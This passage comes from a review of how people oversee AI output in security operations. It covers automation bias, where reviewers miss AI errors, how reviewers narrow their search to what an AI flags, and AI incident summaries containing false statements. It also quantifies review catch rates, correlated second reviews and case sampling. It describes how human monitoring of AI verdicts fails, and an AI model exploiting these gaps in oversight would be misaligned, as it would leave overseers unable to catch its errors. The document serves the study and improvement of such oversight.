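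Analysts may check code partly by describing it in their own words. Participants who named more functions and variables themselves understood the programs better, but understanding did not rise with the number of names the model inserted. Participants also did better when they read the model's summary of a function and then renamed the function by hand. Basque and colleagues suggest that choosing a name makes an analyst commit to a hypothesis about the code. It may also be that participants named more functions because they already understood them, since a function is easier to name once it is understood.

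### Where code reviewers look

AI comments can draw a reviewer's attention away from the rest of the program. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, inserted 48 quality problems into 12 short programs and asked 29 developers to review them. The developers completed 72 reviews, 24 in each of three conditions:

- **Manual:** the developer had no AI help.
- **ChatGPT:** the developer started from a review by GPT-4, with whatever mistakes and gaps it had.
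- **Perfect:** the developer started from a review that covered every inserted problem. The researchers had written it and had ChatGPT rephrase it, but told developers that it was automatic.

Developers who worked alone commented on widely varying parts of the code. Those who started from either kind of review mostly commented on the parts it had marked. They kept 89% of the issues that ChatGPT had raised. The ChatGPT group found more minor problems than the developers who worked alone, but not a larger number of serious ones.

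The 89% measures agreement, not over-reliance, because Tufano and colleagues did not plant false comments, and a developer who kept a correct comment was right to do so. The narrower search is more worrying for security, because when the AI reports nothing, a reviewer cannot tell whether the code is clean or the AI missed something. It could also weaken the case for a second reviewer, since two people who start from the same AI list are likely to look in the same places and miss the same flaws.

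The experiment did not show that the narrower search made reviewers miss more serious problems, but with only 24 reviews per condition, it could have failed to detect a moderate effect. Most of the inserted problems were also maintainability issues, such as duplicated code or inaccurate documentation, and developers looking for vulnerabilities might search more widely.

The effect on security depends on what the AI flags. According to *From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026), existing AI reviewers comment too much on style and best practice and too little on correctness and security. People who follow those comments may spend their time on variable names and overlook a missing permission check. The paper's benchmark also excludes human comments that a reviewer could not have made from the changed lines alone. This makes comparisons between tools fair, but some security flaws are visible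 only to someone who also reads the code that calls the changed function.

Even the perfect reviews saved no time, because developers still had to interpret each comment and check it against the code. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes a similar delay in randomised trials at Meta, where an AI generated patches to address reviewers' comments on their colleagues' code. Reviews took longer when reviewers could see the patches, because they felt responsible for checking them too. The delay disappeared when Meta collapsed the patches in the reviewer's view but still showed them to the colleague who had written the code. Some of the time saved presumably came from reviewers checking less of the AI's work.

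Reviewers might still search for problems themselves if the AI comments only when asked. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) reports that developers at the Swedish company WirelessCar tried one tool that gave its review at the start and another that only answered questions. They generally preferred to have the AI's review first, though this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. But Tufano's results suggest that developers who start from an AI review tend to look only at the code it flags.

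### Editing an AI incident report

The model's errors were much more frequent in a study of incident summaries at Google. In *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response*, Kramer, Rosique and colleagues (2025) worked with 18 of the company's security analysts, 12 of whom had more than ten years of experience. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model, summarised the investigation records of 50 real incidents from 2022 and 2023. All but one of the researchers worked for Google.

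First, 15 analysts compared the model's summaries with those written by analysts at the time of the incidents. They preferred the human summary in 128 of 211 comparisons (61%) and gave their reasons.

| Type of incident | Preferred the human summary | Said the AI summary was incomplete | Said the AI summary had factual errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in to a cloud system | 67% | 23% | 51% |
| Unauthorised cryptocurrency mining | 49% | 26% | 42% |
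| Exposed password or key | 60% | 38% | 43% |
| Malware | 79% | 62% | 40% |
| Phishing | 49% | 24% | 34% |
| All | 61% | 35% | 42% |

Some of the errors could have misled people acting on the summaries. One summary gave the impression that security software had blocked malware before it ran, although the malware's first stage had run. Another included a claim, found nowhere in the record, that a project's owner was working to improve security. A third left out the finding that nobody seemed to have used an exposed key.

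The percentages include only the problems that analysts mentioned when explaining a preference, so the real error rates may be higher. The prompt probably caused some of the omissions analysts complained about, such as missing technical details, because it asked for two or three sentences without technical words. The human summaries had gaps too, and in 41% of comparisons analysts praised the AI summary as more complete. They mentioned factual errors in the human summary in only 4%. In one of those cases, the analyst said the human summary contained hallucinations, apparently mistaking it for the AI's.

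Analysts edited 75 of the model's drafts. They reported correcting factual errors in 59% of the drafts and adding detail to 72%. The median edit changed 27% of the text. One analyst found three false statements in a single draft: that contractors were employees, that investigators had identified one of them, and that the case was closed because it needed no action. Investigators had actually closed it for lack of data.

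Kramer and colleagues had two analysts who had not taken part earlier compare the edited drafts with the original human summaries. The analysts preferred the edited draft in 116 of 150 comparisons (77%) and the human summary in 17, and considered the two about equal in the other 17. Kramer and colleagues did not count the omissions and factual errors that survived editing, and a reader may well prefer a clear, detailed summary that still contains a false statement. The researchers warn that tired analysts could let some of the model's errors through.

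The AI draft may also explain only part of the 77%. The original authors wrote their summaries during real work, perhaps in a hurry, while the editors were in a study and had instructions on what makes a good summary. The 67 summaries that analysts in the same study wrote from scratch would have made a fairer comparison, but the two judges did not assess them.

Editing took an average of 250 seconds and writing from scratch took 310, a difference that could be due to chance. Both times include reading about an unfamiliar incident. At work, the person who edits the draft has usually already investigated the case, so they should find it easier to notice an error.

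Having AI write the draft could also remove a check on the investigation. One analyst said that writing a summary forced them to step back and confirm they had answered the original questions and followed up the leads. An analyst who edits an AI draft, even an accurate one, may never notice that the investigation was incomplete.

### Does an AI label cause distrust?

Reviewers can also reject good advice because it comes from a machine. *Algorithm Perception When Using Threat Intelligence in Vulnerability Risk Assessment* (van Gerwen, Papotti and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this happens with threat intelligence. The researchers gave 57 master's students in computer science eight reports each from the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises organisations on how urgent a vulnerability is. They attributed each report's final recommendation to either a human expert or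 an AI algorithm, and varied whether the recommendation fitted the evidence in the text.

The NCSC estimates how likely an attack is by adding up points for ten questions, such as whether the attacker needs a password and whether attack code is available. A total of 19 to 27 means a medium likelihood, and 28 or more means high. A judgement that experts expect attacks soon adds two points, which alone can move a flaw from medium (27) to high (29). Readers have little means of checking that judgement, so they may rely heavily on the source's reputation.

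Students disagreed with the recommendation more often when they thought it came from an AI, but they did not consider the AI more biased than the human expert. Their bias ratings for the two were statistically equivalent, within a margin that medicines regulators use to compare drugs. Students described the source as biased only when they disagreed with its recommendation.

Even mild distrust can lead reviewers to reject many more correct recommendations than wrong ones. If 90 of an AI's 100 recommendations are right, and the AI label leads reviewers to reject an extra tenth of both the right and the wrong ones, they would catch one more error but lose nine correct recommendations.

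The result may not apply to working analysts. The students took part for a little course credit, and van Gerwen and colleagues call the study a preliminary effort. In Microsoft's phishing trial, where analysts knew how often the agent was right, seeing a "harmless" verdict made them more likely to agree with it. The students may have been more sceptical because they didn't have that information.

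Believing that people are involved can also remove distrust of an algorithm's advice. Van Gerwen and colleagues cite an experiment by Whyte that included military professionals. In a cyber conflict scenario, they were averse to intelligence from an algorithm unless they believed a human was in the loop, even though the information was the same. A note that an analyst has reviewed an AI report could therefore make readers less critical, even if the review caught nothing.

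### Does expertise protect reviewers?

Expertise seems to help people understand a program, but there is little evidence that it protects them from an AI's false claims. Basque and colleagues compared the ten participants who had the highest understanding rates when using the model with the ten who had the lowest. Nine of the bottom ten were novices, which suggests that the model could not always make up for missing skill. However, five of the top ten were also novices, and the other five were experts.

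The researchers do not say whether the three people who reported the invented overflow were experts or novices, but they write that hallucinations about vulnerabilities harmed some experts. One expert admitted to missing important details by relying too much on the model. Experts also rated some of the model's features as more useful than their results justified. People who often used language models for reverse engineering understood no more with the tool than the others did. They made 20 requests per program, compared with 35 for the others.

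Among the Dutch centre's student readers, those with more security experience disagreed with recommendations less often. They may have been better at recognising sound advice, or more willing to defer to advice. The analysis treated experience and the AI label as separate factors, so the result applies to advice from both sources and does not show whether experience changed how students reacted to the AI. Knowledge of machine learning had no effect.

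A little knowledge of AI may make people more likely to accept its errors. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) describes an experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries did an identification task in a national security setting. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to algorithms. Automation bias appeared among those with somewhat more knowledge and levelled off among the most knowledgeable. The participants were members of the public, so the results are evidence about familiarity with AI, not security skills.

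Junior analysts caught more attacks than senior analysts in Microsoft's trial, so recent practice at the specific task may matter more than years in the profession. A proper test would give experts and novices the same explanations with planted errors and count how many errors each group accepted.

Some organisations already act as if expertise protects against AI mistakes. The university SOC with the Companion, for example, let only its more experienced analysts use it. That precaution is reasonable, but novices gained most from the model in the reverse-engineering results. If those results apply to SOC work, the restriction excludes the analysts the tool would help most.

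## Why do people accept wrong advice from a machine?

People seem to accept a machine's wrong advice mainly because they stop looking for evidence once they have its answer. The idea that they see contrary evidence and dismiss it has less support. Most of the research comes from aviation, medicine and laboratory tasks. When Tilbury and Flowerday reviewed the literature for *Automation Bias and Complacency in Security Operation Centers*, they found no earlier review that discussed bias, complacency and trust in SOCs.

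### Attention

The best-known experiment used a simulated flight task. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who had a computer to monitor the aircraft with people who had only the instruments. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, gives the details.

The 80 participants, all students, each flew eight trials of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a moving target centred, which took constant attention. They also had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half of them had an aid that announced these events and told them what to press. The researchers warned this group that the aid could miss events or give wrong instructions, but said the gauges and map were always right.

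| What the aid did | Events | Average correct with the aid | Average correct without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave a correct instruction | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Gave no alert | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce (omission errors), while those without it missed 3% of the same events. The aided students also followed 65% of the wrong instructions (commission errors), although the correct information was on the same screen. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six. The 6.0 in the table comes from subtracting the other published averages. It is less impressive than it looks because students without the aid could sometimes avoid an error by doing nothing, for example when the aid wrongly reported a gauge in the red.

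Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) presents the gap as a reason to worry about cockpit design. But the aided students made fewer mistakes overall, because the aid helped them with the ordinary events. It also led them to make mistakes that people without it hardly ever made.

On average, the aided students underrated the aid, thinking it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%. Telling analysts that an AI is fallible may therefore do little, since people can believe this and still not check its output. Students who felt that the aid let them hand over responsibility made more errors of both kinds, though they may have formed that view after relying on it.

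A student who followed a wrong instruction might have ignored the gauges, or might have read them but trusted the computer more. Skitka tried to find out which by giving 70 other students a written scenario. In it, the computer reports a fire in one engine of their aircraft, while the gauges show that the other engine is failing. Each student chose which engine to turn off under 18 sets of conditions, which varied the stated reliability of the computer and the gauges, among other things. The students showed no overall preference for the computer and mostly followed the more reliable source. Scenarios about a car and a nuclear reactor gave the same overall result.

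Skitka concludes that people in the flight task had not looked at the gauges. The evidence is indirect because it comes from a questionnaire with the probabilities written out, which is much easier than flying, and students may have treated it as an arithmetic problem. If the conclusion is right, showing security analysts the contrary evidence should help.

Students in the reactor scenario also preferred action. They sided with the computer in about 68% of choices when it recommended a shutdown and the gauges did not, but in about 31% when the gauges indicated a shutdown and the computer recommended against it. If analysts had the same preference, "malicious" verdicts would persuade them more than "harmless" ones, because a malicious email calls for a response. There was no sign of this in Microsoft's phishing trial, where wrong "harmless" verdicts had the larger measured effect.

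Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in their review *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, attribute both complacency and automation bias to how people allocate attention. Complacency, meaning poor monitoring of an automated system, appears when several tasks compete for a person's attention and the automated one seems to need no supervision. They argue that automation bias depends on a similar process, in which people give less attention to evidence that could contradict the advice. Someone can even look at that evidence without taking it in.

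They also conclude that complacency and automation bias affect experts as well as novices, that simple practice does not overcome complacency, and that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias. Skitka's results broadly agree, and a parallel NASA study found the bias in pilots. Training can reduce commission errors without removing them. In another of Skitka's experiments, students who had learned about the two kinds of error followed an average of 2.6 wrong instructions out of six, compared with 3.8 after ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events.

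One result from the flight task fits the attention account less well. If students with the aid had moved their attention from the gauges to the joystick, they should have tracked the target better than students without it. They did not do significantly better, and they found the session just as hard.

The attention account probably applies to SOCs, where analysts handle many alerts and tools at once. It explains less about Microsoft's trial, in which analysts had a single queue, although they had a reason to hurry. The effect is unlikely to be the same size in SOCs. Unaided students could see every gauge on one screen and missed almost nothing. Intrusions that no tool has flagged may be buried in millions of log entries, so analysts would miss many of them even without AI.

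### Rarity

People miss more targets when targets are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people look for tools among other objects in pictures that resembled luggage scans. Searchers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when one in 100 did. They also gave up sooner when tools were rare.

*Hacking The Human* (Sawyer and Hancock, 2018) found a similar effect with email. Participants in a simulated clerical job dealt with 300 messages, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks. Attacks at the 1% rate were significantly more likely to succeed. Accuracy fell logarithmically as attacks became rarer, so each halving of the attack rate lowered it by about the same amount. Each person in the 1% condition saw only three attacks, so the result depends on averaging over many people. Unlike SOC analysts, whose job is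 to look for attacks, the participants were doing office work.

Sawyer and Hancock call the result a "prevalence paradox" because automation that removes most attacks makes people more likely to miss the rest. The same reasoning applies to a reviewer searching for an AI's errors. A reviewer who finds a wrong verdict every half hour has a reason to keep looking. If the AI improves until a wrong verdict turns up once a week, the reviewer will expect each verdict to be right and will get little practice at recognising a wrong one.

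Suppose an AI gets 100 of 1,000 verdicts wrong and the reviewer catches 70% of the errors, leaving 30. If a better version gets only 50 wrong but the reviewer's catch rate falls to 40%, 30 errors still remain. If the AI gets only ten wrong, at most ten remain, even if the reviewer catches none. The fact that reviewers may catch a smaller share of rare errors is therefore a poor argument against accurate AI, but an organisation can't assume its reviewers' catch rate will stay the same after an upgrade.

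In Microsoft's trial, one in 20 "harmless" verdicts was for a real attack, and analysts missed 46% of these attacks. A good agent in real use would probably make such errors less often, so analysts could miss a larger share of them. To test this directly, researchers would have to vary the AI's error rate and measure what share of the errors analysts catch at each level.

An attacker might also create these conditions on purpose. Sawyer and Hancock discuss how an attacker could make real signals so rare that the human operator fails, without having to defeat the software.

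### Effort

Accepting a verdict takes seconds, while checking it may mean searching logs, opening attachments or reading unfamiliar code. SOC staff named time pressure and fatigue among their explanations for over-reliance, but the best collection of measurements comes from medicine. In *Automation bias*, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2012) reviewed 74 studies, many of them on clinical decision support software, which suggests a diagnosis or treatment. When they pooled comparable results, wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26% compared with no advice. They list workload, time pressure and task complexity among the factors that can make people rely more on advice.

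The 26% is a relative increase. If doctors made the wrong decision in 20% of cases on their own, wrong advice would raise this to about 25%. The effect in Microsoft's trial was larger. Averaged over the two kinds of planted error, analysts were wrong in about 33% of cases without the verdicts and 50% with them, a relative increase of about half. But the trial used only 15 planted errors, so the true difference between medicine and security may be smaller.

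The medical evidence is relevant to SOCs because doctors and SOC analysts both receive frequent automated advice under time pressure. It is weaker evidence about the role of effort. A busy doctor may accept bad advice because checking takes too long or because a heavy workload makes it harder to think clearly, and the pooled figure does not separate these two causes.

Each error also takes more work to find as an AI improves, because its errors become rarer. At the pace of Microsoft's trial, analysts would need more than five hours to catch each attack if one "harmless" verdict in 100 were wrong. They would notice the lost time immediately but might never learn which skipped check would have revealed an attack.

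### Confident writing

The wording and length of a language model's answer also affect how much people trust it, which the aviation experiments could not test because the flight aid only gave short instructions. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues asked 404 people medical questions and showed some of them answers from a fictional AI search engine. When the answers included first-person expressions of doubt, people agreed with the system less and gave more correct answers themselves. In *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues found that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answer even when the extra length did not improve accuracy.

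Neither experiment used security analysts, but the results match those of the CSIRO phishing experiment, whose participants were far more likely to accept definite statements than hedged ones. Professionals can check a claim against the logs, but they have to choose which claims to check, and they have little reason to choose one that is stated confidently. Expressions of doubt also help only if the reader sees them, and analysts at the university SOC sometimes deleted them.

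A model's wording has to match how likely the model is to be right. Removing confident language would not solve the problem on its own, because if a model hedges everything, readers can't tell its weak claims from its strong ones and may reject correct findings.

### A little knowledge of AI

In the nine-country experiment in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, people with a little knowledge of AI relied on it most. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly or fully obscured aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. They then saw a recommendation attributed to either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers, Horowitz and Kahn, scored each participant's background in AI from their familiarity with it, their experience of using it or writing code, and their answers to two factual questions.

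People with the lowest scores changed their answer after AI advice 20% of the time. The rate was 25% for people with middle scores and 16% for those with the highest. The researchers compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know.

Only half of the recommendations were wrong, so people who changed their answers were sometimes correcting a mistake. A low rate of switching could therefore mean good judgement or a refusal to take good advice. Also, few participants scored near the top of the range, and only 25 of about 9,000 answered both factual questions correctly. Three-quarters scored below about a third of the possible maximum.

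In the same experiment, people followed AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, and those who had done well during practice followed it slightly less. Security analysts may therefore rely on an AI most when a case is hard for them, and such cases may be hard for the AI too. Participants also received advice presented as coming from human analysts. They changed their answers more often for a well-tested human than for a well-tested AI, but more often for an AI than for a human when the adviser was still in training. Some of what looks like automation bias may be ordinary willingness to take advice.

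The knowledge curve is weak evidence about SOC staff. Analysts may know more about AI than most of the public, and they see the same tool's results every day, so their experience with it could easily matter more than their general knowledge of AI. The groups also differ by only nine percentage points at most.

### When following the machine is the best policy

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes automation bias as over-reliance, which implies that there is a right amount of reliance. That amount may involve accepting some errors. For example, a person might be wrong in 20% of cases when working alone, while an aid is wrong in 5%. If the person cannot tell which advice is bad, always following the aid is the sensible choice.

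In the flight task, a student who obeyed every instruction and never looked at the gauges would have handled about 88 of the 100 events correctly. Students without the aid averaged 83.7, and those with it averaged 88.7. In Microsoft's trial, analysts would have scored higher by copying the agent. Counting accepted errors therefore can't show that the students or the analysts behaved irrationally.

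The objection is much weaker when contrary evidence is reliable and easy to see. Students in the flight task knew that the gauges were always right, and a glance would have exposed a wrong instruction. Looking took some attention away from the joystick, which needed constant control, but ignoring the gauges on all six occasions is hard to defend as the best policy. The objection is stronger for an analyst who accepts a false claim about a binary program after a long and inconclusive search.

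Several kinds of evidence can help to separate bias from reasonable reliance:

- **Performance against a benchmark:** given the AI's reliability and the cost of each mistake, would a different rule have produced better results? A reviewer who does worse than both copying the AI and ignoring it is using its advice badly.
- **Sensitivity to reliability:** do people follow the AI less when it is wrong more often? Students in Skitka's aircraft scenario adjusted their choices to the stated reliability, which counts against a fixed preference for computers.
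- **Records of checking:** did the reviewer open the evidence that would have exposed the error, and how long would that have taken? Skipping a decisive ten-second check on a high-risk case suggests bias, while skipping an hour of work on a minor alert may not.
- **The same advice from a person:** if people accept it equally often from a colleague, the cause is not specific to machines.

An experiment would need several of these measures at once. Records of whether people checked are especially useful because they also distinguish people who never looked from people who looked and were not persuaded. Microsoft's published results do not include these records.

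Analysts may reasonably copy a reliable AI if that gives the best average result for the least work, but the organisation is then paying for a review that catches no errors. Review justifies its cost only if it finds the AI's mistakes, and an analyst's agreement with a usually correct AI is not evidence that it does.

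## How much review is enough?

If an agent misses 24 attacks in 1,000 reported emails, review would still leave about 11 missed, assuming the reviewers saw the agent's verdicts and did as well as the analysts in Microsoft's phishing trial. Whether 11 is acceptable depends on how much harm a missed attack would do and what else the reviewers could do with their time. Most of the percentages come from the studies named below, but the worked examples are new calculations.

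### Turning a catch rate into remaining errors

Four numbers determine how many attacks get past both the AI and the reviewer:

remaining misses = cases × base rate × (1 − AI recall) × (1 − catch rate)

The first three factors give the number of attacks the AI calls harmless, and the last is the share of those the reviewer also lets through. The catch rate in this formula covers only missed attacks, because reviewers may correct false alarms at a different rate.

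Suppose employees report 1,000 emails, 12% of them malicious, to an agent with 80% precision and 80% recall. It flags 96 of the 120 attacks and misses 24. It also flags 24 harmless emails. In Bono's trial, analysts who saw a wrong "harmless" verdict missed 46% of the attacks, and the control group missed 17%, so:

- with verdicts shown: 1,000 × 0.12 × 0.20 × 0.46 ≈ 11 missed attacks
- with verdicts hidden: 1,000 × 0.12 × 0.20 × 0.17 ≈ 4 missed attacks

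These estimates are rough, and the plausible range is about 8 to 14 with the verdicts and 2 to 7 without them.

Hiding the verdicts also creates far more work. Among the 856 harmless emails that the agent cleared, false alarms would rise from about 120 to 300.

The formula assumes that every email the agent flags stays flagged. Bono's analysts could also dismiss flagged emails, and some of the ones they dismissed were real attacks. The table includes these mistakes, and its totals were calculated before rounding.

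| Result for 1,000 emails | Verdicts shown | Verdicts hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Missed attacks that the agent had also missed | 11 | 4 |
| Missed attacks that the agent had flagged | 12 | 17 |
| **All missed attacks** | **23** | **21** |
| False alarms on emails the agent had cleared | 120 | 300 |
| False alarms on emails the agent had flagged | 13 | 12 |
| **All false alarms** | **133** | **311** |
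| Hours of review | 32 | 39 |

If reviewers have the final word on every email, hiding the agent's verdicts from them barely changes the number of missed attacks, and reviewers who see the verdicts stop only about one more attack than the agent would alone. To get the formula's lower totals, a team would have to treat an email as malicious if either the agent or the reviewer flagged it. It would then miss 11 attacks and investigate about 144 false alarms with verdicts shown, or miss 4 and investigate about 324 with verdicts hidden.

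The problem gets worse as the agent improves. If its recall were 90%, it would miss 12 attacks on its own. Reviewers with the same error rates would recover about six of them but dismiss 13 of the 108 it had flagged, so 18 attacks would get through. At the trial's rates, a reviewer who can overrule every decision dismisses more attacks than they recover once the agent's recall passes about 82%. Real reviewers might dismiss fewer flagged emails if they knew that the agent was more reliable.

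### Adding a second reviewer

If two reviewers each miss 46% of the attacks the agent missed, and their mistakes are independent, both will miss 21% of them (0.46 × 0.46). Of the 24 attacks in the example, five would remain undetected, compared with 11 after one reviewer. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, gives a similar calculation in which a second inspector raises detection from 70% to 91%. However, Cymek warns that people who check the same work are rarely independent.

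The correlation between two reviewers' errors measures how far they miss the same cases. It is 0 if one reviewer's miss says nothing about the other's, and 1 if they miss exactly the same attacks. If each misses a share p and the correlation is ρ, then:

share that both miss = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

If each reviewer misses 46% of attacks and the correlation between their misses is 0.5, both miss about 34%, or eight of the 24 attacks. The second reviewer then catches three more attacks, instead of the six they would catch if the misses were independent, for the same amount of work. The 0.5 is an assumption, because no study has measured this correlation for reviewers of AI security findings.

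Reviewers can have correlated errors without speaking to each other. Suppose half of the missed attacks are convincing forgeries that each reviewer misses 81% of the time, and the other half are clumsy emails that each misses 11% of the time. Each reviewer still misses 46% on average. But the two reviewers both miss the same email about 66% of the time for forgeries and 1% of the time for clumsy emails, or 33% overall, a correlation of about 0.5.

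Showing reviewers the same AI verdicts adds to this. In Bono's control group, which did not see the agent's verdicts, analysts missed 18% of the attacks it had flagged and 17% of those it had called harmless. Analysts who saw the verdicts missed 12% and 46% respectively. Their misses were concentrated on the emails the agent got wrong, so a colleague who saw the same verdicts would tend to miss the same emails. A written explanation could increase the overlap further, because it will be more persuasive for some emails than for others.

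People may also put in less effort when they know someone else is checking, which psychologists call social loafing. Cymek describes experiments on a simulated chemical plant in which people who monitored an automated system in pairs cross-checked it less than people who worked alone. In one experiment, the two partners together did not check significantly more of the system's decisions than a single person did.

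Cymek's own two experiments gave a more favourable result. In both, pairs who searched images for rare targets, one person after the other, found more of them than people working alone. Each experiment had about 20 people working alone and 40 working in pairs. The second inspectors did spend significantly less time searching when they could see the first inspectors' marks, but there was no sign of loafing when they could not.

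Hospitals have more experience of double-checking, and the results there are less encouraging. For *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, Westbrook, Li, Raban and colleagues (2021) observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses of medicine to children. The nurses nearly always did the required second check, but according to the review *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, only about 1% of the checks were fully independent. In most cases, the second nurse already had information from the first. These "primed" checks did not reduce errors compared with a single check, and each double-check took an average of 6.4 minutes.

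Making the second check independent may not be enough either. In a randomised simulation trial, *Is independent double-checking superior to single-checking in medication administration error detection?* (2026), independent double-checks helped experienced nurses find more errors but did not help those early in their careers. The independent checks took about five minutes longer for each set of medicines. The size of the benefit probably differs in security, because nurses usually compare a dose with a written order, which is a more definite task than judging an email. But a security analyst who reads an AI verdict and a colleague's approval before starting is also doing a primed check, not an independent one.

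A team with an hour to spare for second opinions should start with the flagged emails that the first reviewers dismissed. In the example with verdicts shown, the first reviewers would dismiss about 23 emails that the agent had flagged, and about half of those would be real attacks. They would also agree with the agent that about 747 emails were harmless, and only 11 of those, or one in 68, would be attacks.

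### Checking a sample of closed cases

A team that can't review everything can check a random sample of closed cases to estimate how many errors remain. If it finds no errors in n cases, it can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/n. If the true error rate is p, a sample of n cases contains no errors with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. The upper limit on the error rate is about 14% after 20 cases with no errors and 0.5% after 600.

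By the same calculation, if one closed case in 200 is wrong, a team must check about 600 cases for a 95% chance of finding at least one error. This assumes that the checker recognises every error. If the checker recognised only 54% of them, as the trial's analysts who saw the verdicts did, the detectable error rate would fall to 0.27%, and the team would need to check about 1,110 cases.

Epidemiologists have the same difficulty when they test a sample of people or animals for a rare disease with an imperfect test. *Substantiating freedom from parasitic infection by combining transmission model predictions* gives the formula for the share of the sample that tests positive:

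p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

When Bono's analysts reviewed emails that the agent had called harmless, they caught 54% of the attacks (sensitivity, or recall) and correctly cleared 86% of the harmless emails (specificity). If 0.5% of the agent's "harmless" verdicts were wrong, analysts with those rates would flag about 85 emails in a sample of 600, and fewer than two of those would be attacks. A team would have to investigate each of the 85 more thoroughly before using the count to estimate the agent's error rate.

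Similar cases also provide less information than their number suggests. If one detection rule produced 20 of the sampled alerts, the AI has probably judged all 20 correctly or made the same mistake in all of them. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* gives a correction called the design effect:

D = 1 + (b − 1) × ρ

Here b is the number of cases sampled from each group, and ρ is how strongly cases within a group resemble each other. With 20 alerts from each of 30 rules and ρ at 0.1, D is 2.9. The 600 alerts then provide about as much information as 207 unrelated ones. If reviewers find no errors in the sample, the upper bound on the error rate is about 1.5%, rather than the 0.5% that 600 unrelated alerts would give.

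### What SOCs publish about their sampling

Expel, which runs a SOC for other organisations, published its daily sample sizes in *How to measure SOC quality* (Peters and Hencinski, 2021). It took them from ISO 2859-1, an international standard that manufacturers use to inspect batches of goods.

| Work | Typical number per day | Number checked |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | About 500 | 20 |
| Investigations | 30 | 5 |
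| Security incidents | 2 to 3 | All |

In one scheme for checking human analysts' work, a program picks cases at random from the day and night shifts, and an inspector works through a fixed list of questions about each one. A SOC could check an AI's verdicts the same way. A single day's sample of 20 alerts would reveal only very poor performance, but thirty days would provide 600 checks. If the inspectors find no errors in those 600, can recognise every error, and nothing important changes during the month, that is enough to show that the error rate is below 0.5%.

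Peters and Hencinski set the limit at four defects for all three kinds of work. If they meant four wrong cases, the test is very lenient. A SOC that mishandled one alert in five would still pass on about 63% of days, and a sample of three incidents could never fail. They may instead have meant 4%, since ISO defines the acceptance quality limit as a percentage of defective items.

*AI Analyses in the SOC* (Bortoluzzi, 2026) describes how InfoGuard, a Swiss security company, reviews analyses drafted by AI. Every week the company selects cases at random, taking a larger share of the critical ones. Reviewers sort the errors into three classes. Class A includes overlooked serious incidents, Class B covers serious faults with no immediate effect on security, such as an explanation nobody can follow, and Class C covers procedural mistakes. The company tolerates very few Class A errors and more Class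 C errors. It checks more cases when quality falls and fewer when quality stays high.

Bortoluzzi does not give the sample sizes or the error rates found, so outsiders cannot tell how rare an error the scheme could detect. Relaxing the checks after a good run is also risky, because a new model or data source could suddenly change the AI's error rate, and the earlier results might no longer apply. A team should start counting again after such a change.

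Checking critical cases more often makes sense, but the team then has to weight the results to estimate the overall error rate. Suppose it checks 50 of 100 critical cases and finds five errors, and checks 100 of 5,000 routine cases and finds one. The samples suggest about ten errors among all the critical cases and 50 among the routine ones, or 60 in 5,100, which is 1.2%. Without weighting, six errors in 150 checks would give 4%. The estimate of 50 routine errors is very uncertain because it is based on a single error.

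Other companies describe their samples as percentages. Intezer, which sells an AI system for SOCs, has its analysts check a random 5% of the alerts the system processes (Tevet, 2025, *Quality Assurance in Intezer's Autonomous SOC*). The consultancy PwC says about 10% of closed tickets are usually checked, in an announcement of its own product for checking all of them. How rare an error a sample can detect depends mainly on the number of checks, not the percentage. Five per cent of 10,000 alerts is 500 checks, which can put an upper limit of 0.6% on the error rate, while 5% of 200 alerts is ten checks, which can only put the limit at 26%.

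In *How does SOC quality management balance speed and accuracy?*, Expel now promotes AI tools that check every case. Checking every case removes sampling uncertainty, but not the errors that the checker fails to recognise.

### How many hours of review a team needs

Elastic, a software company, received over 1,390 vulnerability reports through the HackerOne platform in the first half of 2026. A senior engineer needs 30 to 60 minutes for a typical report, according to Elastic's *Agents vs. agents*. Reviewing all of them by hand would take 695 to 1,390 hours, or 27 to 53 hours a week. At the same rate, the 600 to 850 reports a year that Elastic used to receive would take about 6 to 16 hours a week.

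The true figure may be lower, because HackerOne's AI screens reports first and engineers can probably reject some quickly. Elastic has also built an AI system to do part of the triage, though a person still makes the final decision on each report.

If reports arrive faster than people can review them, the backlog keeps growing. A team with 40 hours a week for reports that take an hour each would fall behind by about 13 reports a week at Elastic's rate, or 350 in half a year. Delays become long even before that point, because reports do not arrive evenly. In the simplest model of a queue, with one reviewer and random arrivals, the average wait is:

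wait = time per report × u ÷ (1 − u)

If each report takes 45 minutes to review, the wait for review is three working hours when the reviewer spends 80% of working time on reports, and about 14 when the reviewer spends 95%. A team that plans to use all its review time will therefore leave urgent reports waiting unless it moves them to the front of the queue. It will also have a strong incentive to check each report less carefully.

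### Reviewing the likeliest cases first

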